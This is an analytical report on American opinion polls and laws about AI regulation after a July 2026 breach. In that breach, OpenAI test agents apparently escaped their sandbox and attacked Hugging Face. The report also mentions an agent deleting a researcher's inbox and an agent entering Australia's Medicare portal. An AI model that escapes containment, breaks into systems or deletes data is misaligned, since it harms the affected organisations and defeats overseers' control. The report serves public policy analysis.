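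In September, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 91% of American adults thought it was important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who thought it very important. It also found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. Only 33% feared agents more than people who misuse AI. Even if all of them supported the standards, another 53% of adults did too without fearing agents more than misusers. Some of that 53% may still fear agents, so these figures don't show whether that fear drives support for regulation.

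### Support before and after July 2026

If the July breach made people want rules, support for regulation should have risen afterwards. The best baseline comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The share who said too little was 65% in February and March and 68% in June and July. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2, so opinion may not have changed.

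Both rounds of the survey took place too early to capture much reaction to the breach. But the survey can detect changes in opinion. With 1,241 people interviewed both times, it showed opposition to new data centers in respondents' own areas rising from 49% to 61% over the same four months.

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in October, after the breach, 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Support for more regulation was six points higher than in December 2025. If Navigator interviewed about 1,000 people each time, the margin of error on the change is a little over 4 points, so the rise is probably real. But it could have happened before the July breach.

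Trends in Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) suggest that some of the support for regulation predates the summer's incidents. The share of adults who said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. In September, after the incidents, that share was 53%. The big shift in expected harm therefore came before the incidents, which did not visibly add to it.

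Views on the pace of AI development look just as steady. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held this view in February, and Ortutay and Sanders report 64% in late September. The figures are close partly by coincidence, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while nearly everyone in the September poll gave an opinion. Without the unsure group, Pew's figure would be 75%. YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May. Different pollsters' figures are hard to compare, but none of these suggests a jump after July.

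How much people care about the issue has changed more. Navigator asked respondents to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October. That puts AI level with crime and taxes, but far behind the cost of living (61%). The share grew fastest after the breach, but by then the heads of AI companies were also calling for a slowdown, and data centers had become an issue in the midterm elections. We can't tell from Navigator's question which of these people were reacting to.

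The polls could also miss a real effect of the breach. Roughly, if a fear makes people more likely to want regulation,

change in support = change in the share who hold the fear × gap in support between those who hold it and those who don't

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) gives a plausible size for the gap. Of the people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative, 83% said the government had done too little, compared with 57% of those who expected equal amounts of good and harm. Suppose that fear of agents creates the same 26-point gap and that the breach made another 10% of Americans afraid. Support for regulation would then rise by 2.6 points, well within the margin of error on the change in Annenberg's survey. The 10% is an assumption, and attributing the whole gap to fear probably overstates its effect. Even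 so, the breach could have frightened millions of people without any of these polls clearly showing it.

Support was also already so high that it had little room to grow. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May, 77% of registered voters told Fox News it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. The polls are good evidence that the July breach did not create the majority for regulation, though they are weak evidence about whether it added a few points.

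### Do people who see more risk want stricter rules?

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) examines how perceived risk and trust relate to support for regulation. It uses a survey from May to July 2023 of 1,099 American adults recruited to match the population. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the researchers averaged related answers into scores.

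The risk score combined four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that robots or AIs may harm the respondent personally, people in the United States, and future generations. A second score measured support for slowing AI development. A third measured support for bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centers big enough to train it, and on sentient AI. The researchers then estimated an equation for each kind of policy:

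support = a + b₁ × risk + b₂ × trust in government + b₃ × trust in AI companies + b₄ × trust in AI + controls + error

The controls include age, sex, income, education, race, political views and how often people encounter AI. The team estimated the two equations together, using seemingly unrelated regressions, because factors left out of the equations that raise a person's support for a slowdown probably also raise their support for bans.

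| Predictor | Slowing development | Banning advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in government to regulate AI | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 (could be chance) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |

The figures are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores spread. With everything else in the equation equal, someone who scored 1.6 points higher on risk tended to score about 0.8 points higher on slowing AI and about 1 point higher on bans. Risk was by far the strongest predictor. The controls and trust scores explained 28% of the variation in support for a slowdown and 20% for bans, and adding risk raised both figures to 46%.

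Trust in government was by itself almost unrelated to support for either policy, because people who trust the government on AI also tend to trust AI companies, and those who trust companies tend to want fewer limits. Among people with equal trust in companies and in the technology, those who trusted the government more supported regulation more strongly.

These results support the idea that people who think AI is dangerous want to restrict it, but they are much weaker evidence about agents. Someone worried about job losses, surveillance or fake news could agree that AI may harm future generations. The extinction statement comes closest to a fear of losing control, and it had the lowest average of the four, 3.86, which is slightly below the middle of the scale. Harm to future generations averaged 5.07. The survey also took place before agents were common products.

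Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test causation. Fear may lead people to support a ban, but a person who already dislikes AI might agree with both the fearful statements and the ban. The habit of agreeing with any survey statement could also make risk and support for bans look more closely connected than they are. The survey allows a rough check on this habit because it asked about both supporting and opposing regulation that slows AI. Respondents gave an average of 4.90 to supporting it and 3.40 to opposing it, but the second figure would have been 3.10 if everyone had been consistent. The habit therefore seems to exist, but it is probably too small to explain the main result.

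Annenberg's figures on pessimism also suggest that a majority would want more regulation even without fear, though fear makes that majority larger. In the first round, about 22% of respondents expected AI's effect to be very negative. If this group had wanted more regulation only as often as people with mixed expectations did, the share saying there is too little regulation would have been about 60% instead of 65%.

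### Does calling agents "rogue" change what people think?

If critics such as Khlaaf and Moody are right that talk of "rogue" agents misleads the public, language could affect which rules people want.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested part of this in an experiment, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Between January and May 2026 they recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person answered questions about AI, read a packet of articles and then answered more questions. The analysis covers the 815 people who passed a reading test.

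Four of the packets explained either large language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch on Netflix or buy on Amazon. Each topic had two versions with the same content, but only one described the systems in human-like terms. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth packet, which 97 people read, contained unedited warnings about catastrophic risks from AI.

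The questions covered 13 measures. In one set, people read about a harm, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by how responsible they were. Another set asked about loss of control, including whether humans may become unable to turn off very advanced AI. To find the effect of the wording, Hou and colleagues compared how much the two groups' answers changed:

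effect = (after − before, human-like version) − (after − before, plain version)

They judged the results with Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. A factor of 5 in favor of "no effect" means the data are five times as likely if the wording makes no difference as if it does. A factor near 1 means the result is inconclusive. Bayes factors are useful here because they can provide evidence that there is no effect, whereas failing to find one with an ordinary significance test doesn't count as such evidence.

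With both technologies combined, the evidence favored human-like wording having no effect on 12 of the 13 measures, including all three on responsibility and the one on loss of control. The evidence was inconclusive on the other measure, whether AI will match human teachers. The results were less clear for language models alone, which are closer to agents. Human-like wording still did not seem to change how much people blamed developers, but the evidence was inconclusive on loss of control and on how much people blamed the AI itself.

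The alarming packet made readers much more negative about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000) and less confident that testing can make AI safe (Bayes factor of 37). The second result is less reliable than it looks because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading, and there was no comparison group to show how much of the change came from the new questions. Even this packet did not clearly change views on loss of control, and it seems to have had little or no effect on how much people blamed users or developers.

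The experiment is evidence against the strongest version of the complaint about language, that describing AI in human terms quickly shifts blame from companies to machines. It is weaker evidence about the word "rogue", because the packets explained how technology works and did not describe a break-in. "Rogue" also means that an agent escaped its limits, and the results for the alarming packet suggest that content can affect readers even when style does not. People also see headlines about "rogue" agents for months, while the experiment took about 40 minutes.

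A more direct test would give people one of two short accounts of the Hugging Face breach. Both would give the same facts, but one would say that OpenAI's agents went rogue and the other that OpenAI failed to contain them. Readers would say who should pay for the damage and which rules they want. Hou and colleagues did not ask about regulation, so their results can't show whether language affects support for it.

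### What people choose after hearing both sides

Support for regulation might be shallow if people have heard only one side. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, University of Maryland, 2025) describes a survey designed to avoid this. In July and August 2025, 1,202 adults read a briefing and the best arguments for and against several proposals before deciding whether to support them. Experts from each side had checked the material. The questionnaire mentioned concerns that AI might "unintentionally cause harm or be misused", so it did not favor one worry over the other.

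Arguments against regulation, such as that too much caution would hurt innovation, convinced between 59% and 69% of respondents. Arguments for regulation convinced more, between 77% and 84%. In the end, 79% wanted AI programs that make important decisions about people's lives to pass a government test before use, and 78% wanted the government to be able to audit programs already in use. At least 38% of respondents must have found an argument against regulation convincing and still supported the tests. Support had barely changed since March 2024, when the figures were 81% and 77%.

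This suggests that support for regulation is more than a reflex, at least for these proposals. But the proposals had little to do with agents. They covered programs used in areas such as hiring, banking and healthcare, and the tests would look for illegal or biased decisions and security weaknesses. A ban on deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes) in campaign advertisements, which addresses only misuse, was just as popular, at 80%.

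The proposal that most directly addressed fear of autonomy was a treaty banning weapons that fire without human control. One argument for it was that such weapons might get out of control. Support fell from 81% in 2024 to 74%. If fear of autonomous machines were the main reason people want regulation, we might expect this proposal to be the most popular and to be gaining support. However, the treaty also raises questions about war and rival countries, so this is only a rough test.

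The sample came from volunteer panels, and only 7.9% of the people invited responded. The survey is therefore better evidence of how people react to arguments than of the exact share of Americans who want each rule.

### Distrust, jobs and other reasons to want rules

People who have never thought about agents have many other reasons to want AI regulated, including distrust of AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who said the people leading AI development do not represent their interests rose from 37% to 47%. When Navigator asked people to pick the three groups they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts and 21% chose AI companies.

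A person can think OpenAI was careless without believing that its agents chose anything, so distrust of companies fits the tool view well. Distrust is also hard to separate from fear. Bullock and colleagues found that the link between distrusting companies and wanting a slowdown was about half as strong after they accounted for perceived risk. Distrust may make AI seem more dangerous, or seeing AI as dangerous may make people distrust the companies building it.

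Concern about jobs is another reason people support regulation. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in the year to March 2026, much more than demand for regulation did. In a 2024 experiment by Heinrich and Witko, cited by Bullock and colleagues, presenting AI as a replacement for workers increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology.

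More people worry about AI's effect on privacy than on jobs, though privacy gets less attention in the debate about agents. In Annenberg's surveys, 69% of respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on personal privacy and data security, the highest share for any of the 13 areas covered. Children's safety online came next, at 61%.

Misuse is the concern that is hardest to separate from autonomous harm. Navigator asked people for their top two concerns about AI, and 44% chose safety and security, more than chose the economy or society (35% each). But Navigator's description of that answer included cyberattacks, scams and dangerous weapons as well as "AI threatening humanity", so people afraid of scammers would have picked the same answer as people afraid of rogue agents.

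Many people who use AI often or feel positive about it still want more regulation. Navigator found that 62% of frequent users and 57% of people who love the technology wanted more. In Annenberg's first round, 43% of the small group who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country said there was too little regulation. In the second round, 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little, compared with 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month.

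### Why the polls range from 54% to 86%

Some of the most quoted polls on AI regulation come from groups that campaign for it. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, released a survey of 2,000 adults from autumn 2025 (Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). The progressive campaign group Demand Progress (2025) also surveyed 2,000 adults.

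These groups don't consistently report more support than universities do, and question wording affects reported support more than the sponsor does.

| Survey | What people could choose | For more or stricter rules | For the alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Support or oppose independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% | 9% |
| Program for Public Consultation | Whether to require government tests before use, after arguments on both sides | 79% | Not reported |
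| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Navigator Research | More regulation or less | 66% | 12% |
| AI Policy Institute | Required government review or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Rutgers | Strict regulation because of risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% | 25% |
| Demand Progress | More oversight even if progress is slower, or faster progress with less oversight | 54% | 23% |

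The highest figure in the table comes from a university, Quinnipiac, and the lowest from a campaign group, Demand Progress. Both questions mentioned slower progress, but Quinnipiac described one appealing proposal and asked people to support or oppose it. Demand Progress asked people to choose between two directions or say they were unsure, and 23% were unsure. Support for regulation is generally lower when a question offers a reasonable alternative, but regulation still leads by at least two to one.

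Support for a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's depends heavily on the alternative offered. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 21% chose the ban over mandatory standards, while 63% chose it over no regulation. People who saw only the first figure would think voters far less radical than people who saw only the second.

Questions that offer no alternative are even harder to interpret. The institute found that 86% of voters agreed that the most powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch. The wording seems to give little reason to disagree, since it included no drawbacks or details of how the switch would work. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, heavily regulated development had the most support among people who work in AI. But 52% of them also supported unrestricted development, so some must have supported both.

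The AI Policy Institute recruited its voters from volunteer panels, and its sample may be unusual in other ways. It found that concern about AI rose with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over. Annenberg and the Associated Press, which both used randomly recruited panels, found young adults more negative than older ones. The pollsters asked different questions, but the conflicting age patterns are a reason to put more weight on the random samples.

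### The comparison nobody has published

These surveys don't show whether fear of agents leads people to want rules. A survey would need to measure that fear separately from other fears and compare it with the rules each person prefers, and none of them reports such a comparison.

The AI Policy Institute came close to testing whether fear drives support for regulation, but it asked about both in one question. It found that 84% of voters agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. Voters couldn't agree with one part and reject the other, so the result can't show that the fear causes the support.

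Bryson Gillette's survey addressed this question more directly by testing what people know about AI. It asked respondents which of 16 things AI can already do, from recommending films to deceiving humans and acting to prevent its own shutdown. The 24% with the highest scores were more worried about advanced AI and wanted stronger regulation. For example, 72% of them thought the possibility of systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways was a good reason not to develop AI as capable as human experts, compared with 56% of the lowest scorers.

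The score partly measures the belief in question, because the answer key treats resisting shutdown as something AI can already do. A person who sees agents as tools might lose a point for disagreeing. But most of the questions were about other things, and high scorers were also more worried about risks that don't depend on agents' choices. They were 17 points more likely than low scorers to be concerned about concentrated wealth and power, and 14 points more likely to be concerned about mass unemployment. High scorers may just know more about AI and its problems in general.

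Quinnipiac asked the same people about agents, misuse and safety standards, so it could publish a first comparison without a new survey. If, say, 95% of those who put agents first supported the standards, compared with 80% of those who put misuse first, fear of agents would look like a plausible extra reason for wanting rules. If the two groups were equally supportive, that fear would look much less important. But nearly everyone supports the standards, and people who fear agents could agree with others that AI needs rules and still want much stricter ones. The question about the pace of development would therefore probably reveal more. On that question, 30% of adults wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them only to slow down.

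## The rules each view asks for and the laws being made

People who disagree about why agents cause harm usually want different rules. Those who blame careless companies want courts and regulators to punish carelessness. Those who think agents increasingly choose their own methods want governments to act earlier, by testing models or slowing their development. Others would limit what any agent can do without a person's approval, regardless of who is to blame. Governments have used parts of all these ideas, but lawyers still dispute whether any of the main AI laws covered the attack on Hugging Face.

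### Making companies pay for carelessness

People who hold the tool view can start from existing law, under which a company that fails to take reasonable care can owe money to the people it harms. American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A company is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the chance of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that pausing OpenAI's test would have cost $1 million and that a break-in would do $20 million of damage. OpenAI should then have paused once the chance of a break-in passed 5%. These sums are invented, but they show why critics make so much of the missed warnings. Each alert raised P, while the cost of pausing stayed about the same.

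Liability works only if somebody sues. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese technology site's article on unreleased models and the law, notes that Hugging Face has not publicly pursued OpenAI and has worked with it to repair the damage. It adds that a person who did the same things would have committed a series of crimes. But the main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI intended that. Lawsuits are also a weak deterrent against catastrophe, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth.

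In smaller cases, it can be unclear whom to sue. *Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026), which draws on interviews with experts from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, found no settled way to divide responsibility among the businesses behind an agent. A court hearing the gym case would have to consider the responsibility of the user, the makers of OpenClaw and the booking software, and Anthropic.

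Engineering standards would make such cases easier to decide, since a court could ask whether each party had followed them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports on a meeting that Singapore organized in May. A companion report sets out ten principles for agents, including limited access and auditing, which Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend, and a way for people to interrupt an agent. The main report says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Khlaaf and other critics of OpenAI would agree.

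### Testing, limiting and slowing down

People who hold the emergent-autonomy view doubt that punishment after the fact is enough, because some harms would be impossible to undo. They want independent testers to check a model for dangerous abilities and tendencies before a company may release it. Some would also forbid companies to build systems above a certain level of capability until the companies can show that people will stay in control.

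Many also want a guaranteed way to turn a model off. The AI Policy Institute describes three layers of control: governments can restrict access to the specialized chips needed for advanced AI, companies can cut off or restrict a model that is already running, and somebody can disconnect the power or network at a data center. OpenAI had the last two in July but did not know it needed them, so an off switch is of little use without monitoring.

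The July breach happened during a test and mostly involved an unreleased model, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. This gives people who fear autonomous agents good reason to want rules for training and internal use too, though compliance with those rules is harder for outsiders to check.

Soares goes further and wants a worldwide agreement to slow AI development. The Star compares this to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union regulated nuclear weapons despite their rivalry. That precedent suggests rivals can cooperate, but checking compliance would be harder with AI, since a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

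### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its role in the breach, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and warns that if they succeed, AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Companies and countries may then need to slow down to gain time, but competition discourages each from doing so alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

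The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, all employees of companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Of these, 867 gave their names and 267 stayed anonymous, according to a copy of the list that GitHub user akrolsmir saved that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). By 2 August the total had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026).

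Many of the signatories were senior, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer also signed, as did Summer Yue, the Meta researcher whose inbox an agent had deleted in February. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter from their official accounts, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), which covers the letter and the reaction to it.

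The letter's signatories asked for less than some headlines implied. As Nolan (2026) correctly reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they requested tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their statement doesn't mention Hugging Face or rogue agents, though some of the attached comments address related risks. Dawn Song of Meta cites ExploitGym, the test from which OpenAI's agents escaped, as evidence that agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software. Micah Carroll of OpenAI worries about both misuse and misalignment.

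The list can't show what most employees think, because only people who agreed would sign. It is better evidence that the companies' leaders see competition as a real obstacle. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying after the breach, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development." A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals and may do little for safety, because the rivals carry on. Thinking Machines' chief scientist, John Schulman, wrote that he would like the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

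### Keeping a person in charge

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk grows with the control people give up. That argument leads to simpler rules, which do not depend on what an agent intends. A regulator could ban some levels of autonomy or require a person's approval for certain actions. Mohanty, for example, asks whether an agent that organizes a party should have a spending limit.

Support for human control reaches well beyond AI researchers. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a March statement on keeping humans in charge of AI, include teachers' and actors' unions, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Future of Life Institute.

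Requiring a person to approve every action an agent takes would not work. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports that the attack on Hugging Face involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Approving them all at ten seconds each would take one person about 47 hours. Approval makes more sense for rare and important steps, such as giving an agent internet access, spending a large sum or restarting a test after an escape. Mohanty's experts expect meaningful oversight to become harder as agents grow more autonomous, which is an argument for choosing those steps carefully.

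### Where the demands agree and where they clash

Nearly everyone in this debate wants companies to report serious incidents. People who see agents as tools want the reports as evidence of negligence, while people who fear growing autonomy want them as early warnings. Both groups also want monitoring, and outside experts to check companies' safety claims. The Singapore meeting drew contributors from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. The contributors listed shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents among their research priorities.

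Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Soares most about limiting AI capability. They oppose restricting who can have powerful AI, while he wants to slow its development. A company can't satisfy both sides by improving its sandbox, because that would only delay the problem if Soares is right. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a halt would give up large benefits for little safety.

The same conflict arises over models that anyone can download. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it or switch off every copy, so limits on capability would especially restrict companies that release models this way. A separate letter that summer defended these open-weight models as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. Willison reports that Anthropic did not sign it and instead warned about misuse and about authoritarian governments overtaking the United States, though the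 company said it had never called for a ban on open weights.

Approval rules appeal both to people who fear agents and to people who think agents are clumsy. But a strict rule would remove much of the reason to buy agents. One executive at an AI company told Mohanty that "autonomy is not inherently bad" and that the real issue is which safeguards it needs.

### The case against new rules

Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump opposes slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage. That is a serious objection to a slowdown in one country, but a weaker one to the letter's proposal, since the signatories want an international effort for much the same reason. China's president, Xi Jinping, has warned of "loss of control" of AI, and Chinese scientists helped lead the Singapore meeting. Neither commits the Chinese government to anything, though, and a treaty would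 need a way to catch cheating. Trump's concern also has little bearing on liability, because making OpenAI pay for a break-in would not stop it from building better models.

The White House had set out its general approach in July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan treats AI as a race that the United States must win. It directs federal agencies to remove rules that hold AI back and to consider steering AI funding away from states with burdensome AI laws. It opposes broad regulation but supports some safety work, including research on controlling AI systems and government testing of the most advanced models for national security risks.

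People skeptical of regulation also argue that premature rules could sacrifice some of AI's benefits. In the AI Policy Institute's summary of their case, AI is already speeding up drug discovery, giving more people access to legal and medical expertise, and helping small businesses compete with large ones. How much would be lost depends on the rule. A large company can publish a safety plan at very little expense, while a halt to training could delay useful products for everyone.

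Some people also worry that fear of rogue agents helps the biggest companies. OpenAI can meet a costly safety rule more easily than a small competitor can. According to Huxiu, some critics of the July letter suspected that leading companies wanted to change the rules because they were losing ground. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objected on the day of the letter that preaching AI doom and centralizing control was more dangerous, although Meta's chief scientist had signed it.

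OpenAI's change of position on California's law gives this suspicion some support. The company had opposed the law but asked the state in August to strengthen it. Cobo, a digital wallet company that reposted the news, says OpenAI wants the law to require companies to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve security throughout a model's development. OpenAI had just adopted similar monitoring, so the requirement would raise its rivals' costs more than its own. The rule could still be good, since it addresses exactly what went wrong in July. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which protects small companies from most of the cost.

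### The European Union's new powers

The EU's AI Act is the broadest law now in force. It requires developers of the most advanced models to address risks of large-scale harm, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control, offensive hacking and dangerous weapons among those risks. The Act therefore covers loss of control, which people who hold the emergent-autonomy view fear most, but it places every duty on companies, an approach closer to the tool view.

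These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate breaches, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press. Officials can now demand technical records, examine models and question staff, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). Rules that took effect on 10 August govern how companies must give access to their models and how the Commission appoints independent experts to evaluate those models. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office is adding 38 people to handle the work.

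The Commission said on 1 September that it had sent questions to more than 30 companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes this as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Commission asked leading developers, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models can't break out of. On 9 October it also called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

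As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing to do so, possibly in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

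The main legal obstacle is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't apply to the tests at all. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's case against OpenAI may be easier to make for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already a public product, than for the unreleased research model.

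### California, New York and Illinois

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which are those that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also send that office regular assessments of the risks from using their models internally, according to the law firm O'Melveny, and can owe up to $1 million for each violation. The bill doesn't prescribe any particular safety standard, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

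The law partly reflects the emergent-autonomy view, since its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control. But loss of control counts as a reportable critical incident only if it causes death or injury, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The similar break-ins at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

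Even when a company reports an incident, the public may learn little. According to CalMatters (2025), the state shares incident reports with legislators and the governor but will not release them under public records law, and companies' trade secrets may be redacted. The state will begin publishing summaries in 2027. Enforcement has also been uncertain. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model. OpenAI denies this, and the attorney general's office would not tell Fortune (2026) whether it was investigating.

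New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has added annual audits by outsiders, according to Huxiu's article on unreleased models, and both sides of the debate ought to like them. The article also notes that the Illinois law explicitly covers the development of models. The law's main disclosure duties still begin when a company deploys a model, as California's do.

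### Federal action in the United States

Congress has bills that fit each view. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defects, an almost pure version of the tool view. On the same day, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to put advanced systems through a federal testing program before deploying them. The bill lists loss of control among the dangers.

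By June 2026, according to the AI Policy Institute, federal proposals differed on whether the government's review of powerful models before release should be voluntary or compulsory, and on whether states should keep their own AI laws in the meantime. The second question matters because state laws contain most of the specific duties that American developers now have.

The Federal Trade Commission is using a much older law against unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, and Axios later reported that it was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. People who hold the tool view prefer this kind of enforcement of existing law. The agency can compare what a company told customers about its safeguards with what it did, without deciding whether an agent chose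 anything. The investigation is a little surprising, because under the 2025 action plan the agency was supposed to review older cases for legal theories that might burden AI companies.

### Australia and Britain

Information Age reported in November that Australia's government is planning tougher AI rules after an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare portal. A duty to report breaches would address OpenAI's long delay in disclosing this one, whichever view of agents is correct.

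On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" of international AI principles, which Britain will pursue when it leads the G20 in 2027. His office says it would cover human oversight, independent checks, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial uses of AI. The emphasis on human control is closest to the position of Mitchell and colleagues, but Burnham also warned that AI may soon improve itself without human direction, which the emergent-autonomy camp fears too. He has indicated that international principles should come before the British AI law that a parliamentary committee requested in September.

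### The Hugging Face breach under each set of rules

The July breach shows how much these approaches differ in practice. The first three rows of the table describe existing law, and the last two describe proposed rules.

| Rules | Before the attack | During the attack | Afterwards | Who answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence law | Take reasonable care to contain the test | Act on warnings | Pay for losses, if Hugging Face sues and wins | OpenAI, to Hugging Face |
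| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks, though lawyers dispute whether this covers internal tests | Keep track of serious incidents | Report serious incidents without undue delay | OpenAI, to the European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety plan, follow it and report on risks from internal use | No specific duty | No report, according to the state | OpenAI, to the attorney general, if it broke its own plan |
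| Tests and limits on capability | Show that people can control the model before training or testing it further | Stop once the model crosses a set limit | Pass an outside review before resuming | OpenAI, and any regulator that gave approval |
| Limits on autonomy | Restrict the agents' access and get approval for any internet connection | Have a person approve each restart after an escape | Show who approved what | OpenAI, and the staff who approved the steps |

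Hugging Face has a fairly strong negligence case, because OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet in May. OpenAI might try to put some of the blame on the users who left their credentials exposed, or on the maker of the flawed software service that the agents exploited. The damages could also be modest, since the known harm was mostly copied data and cleanup work.

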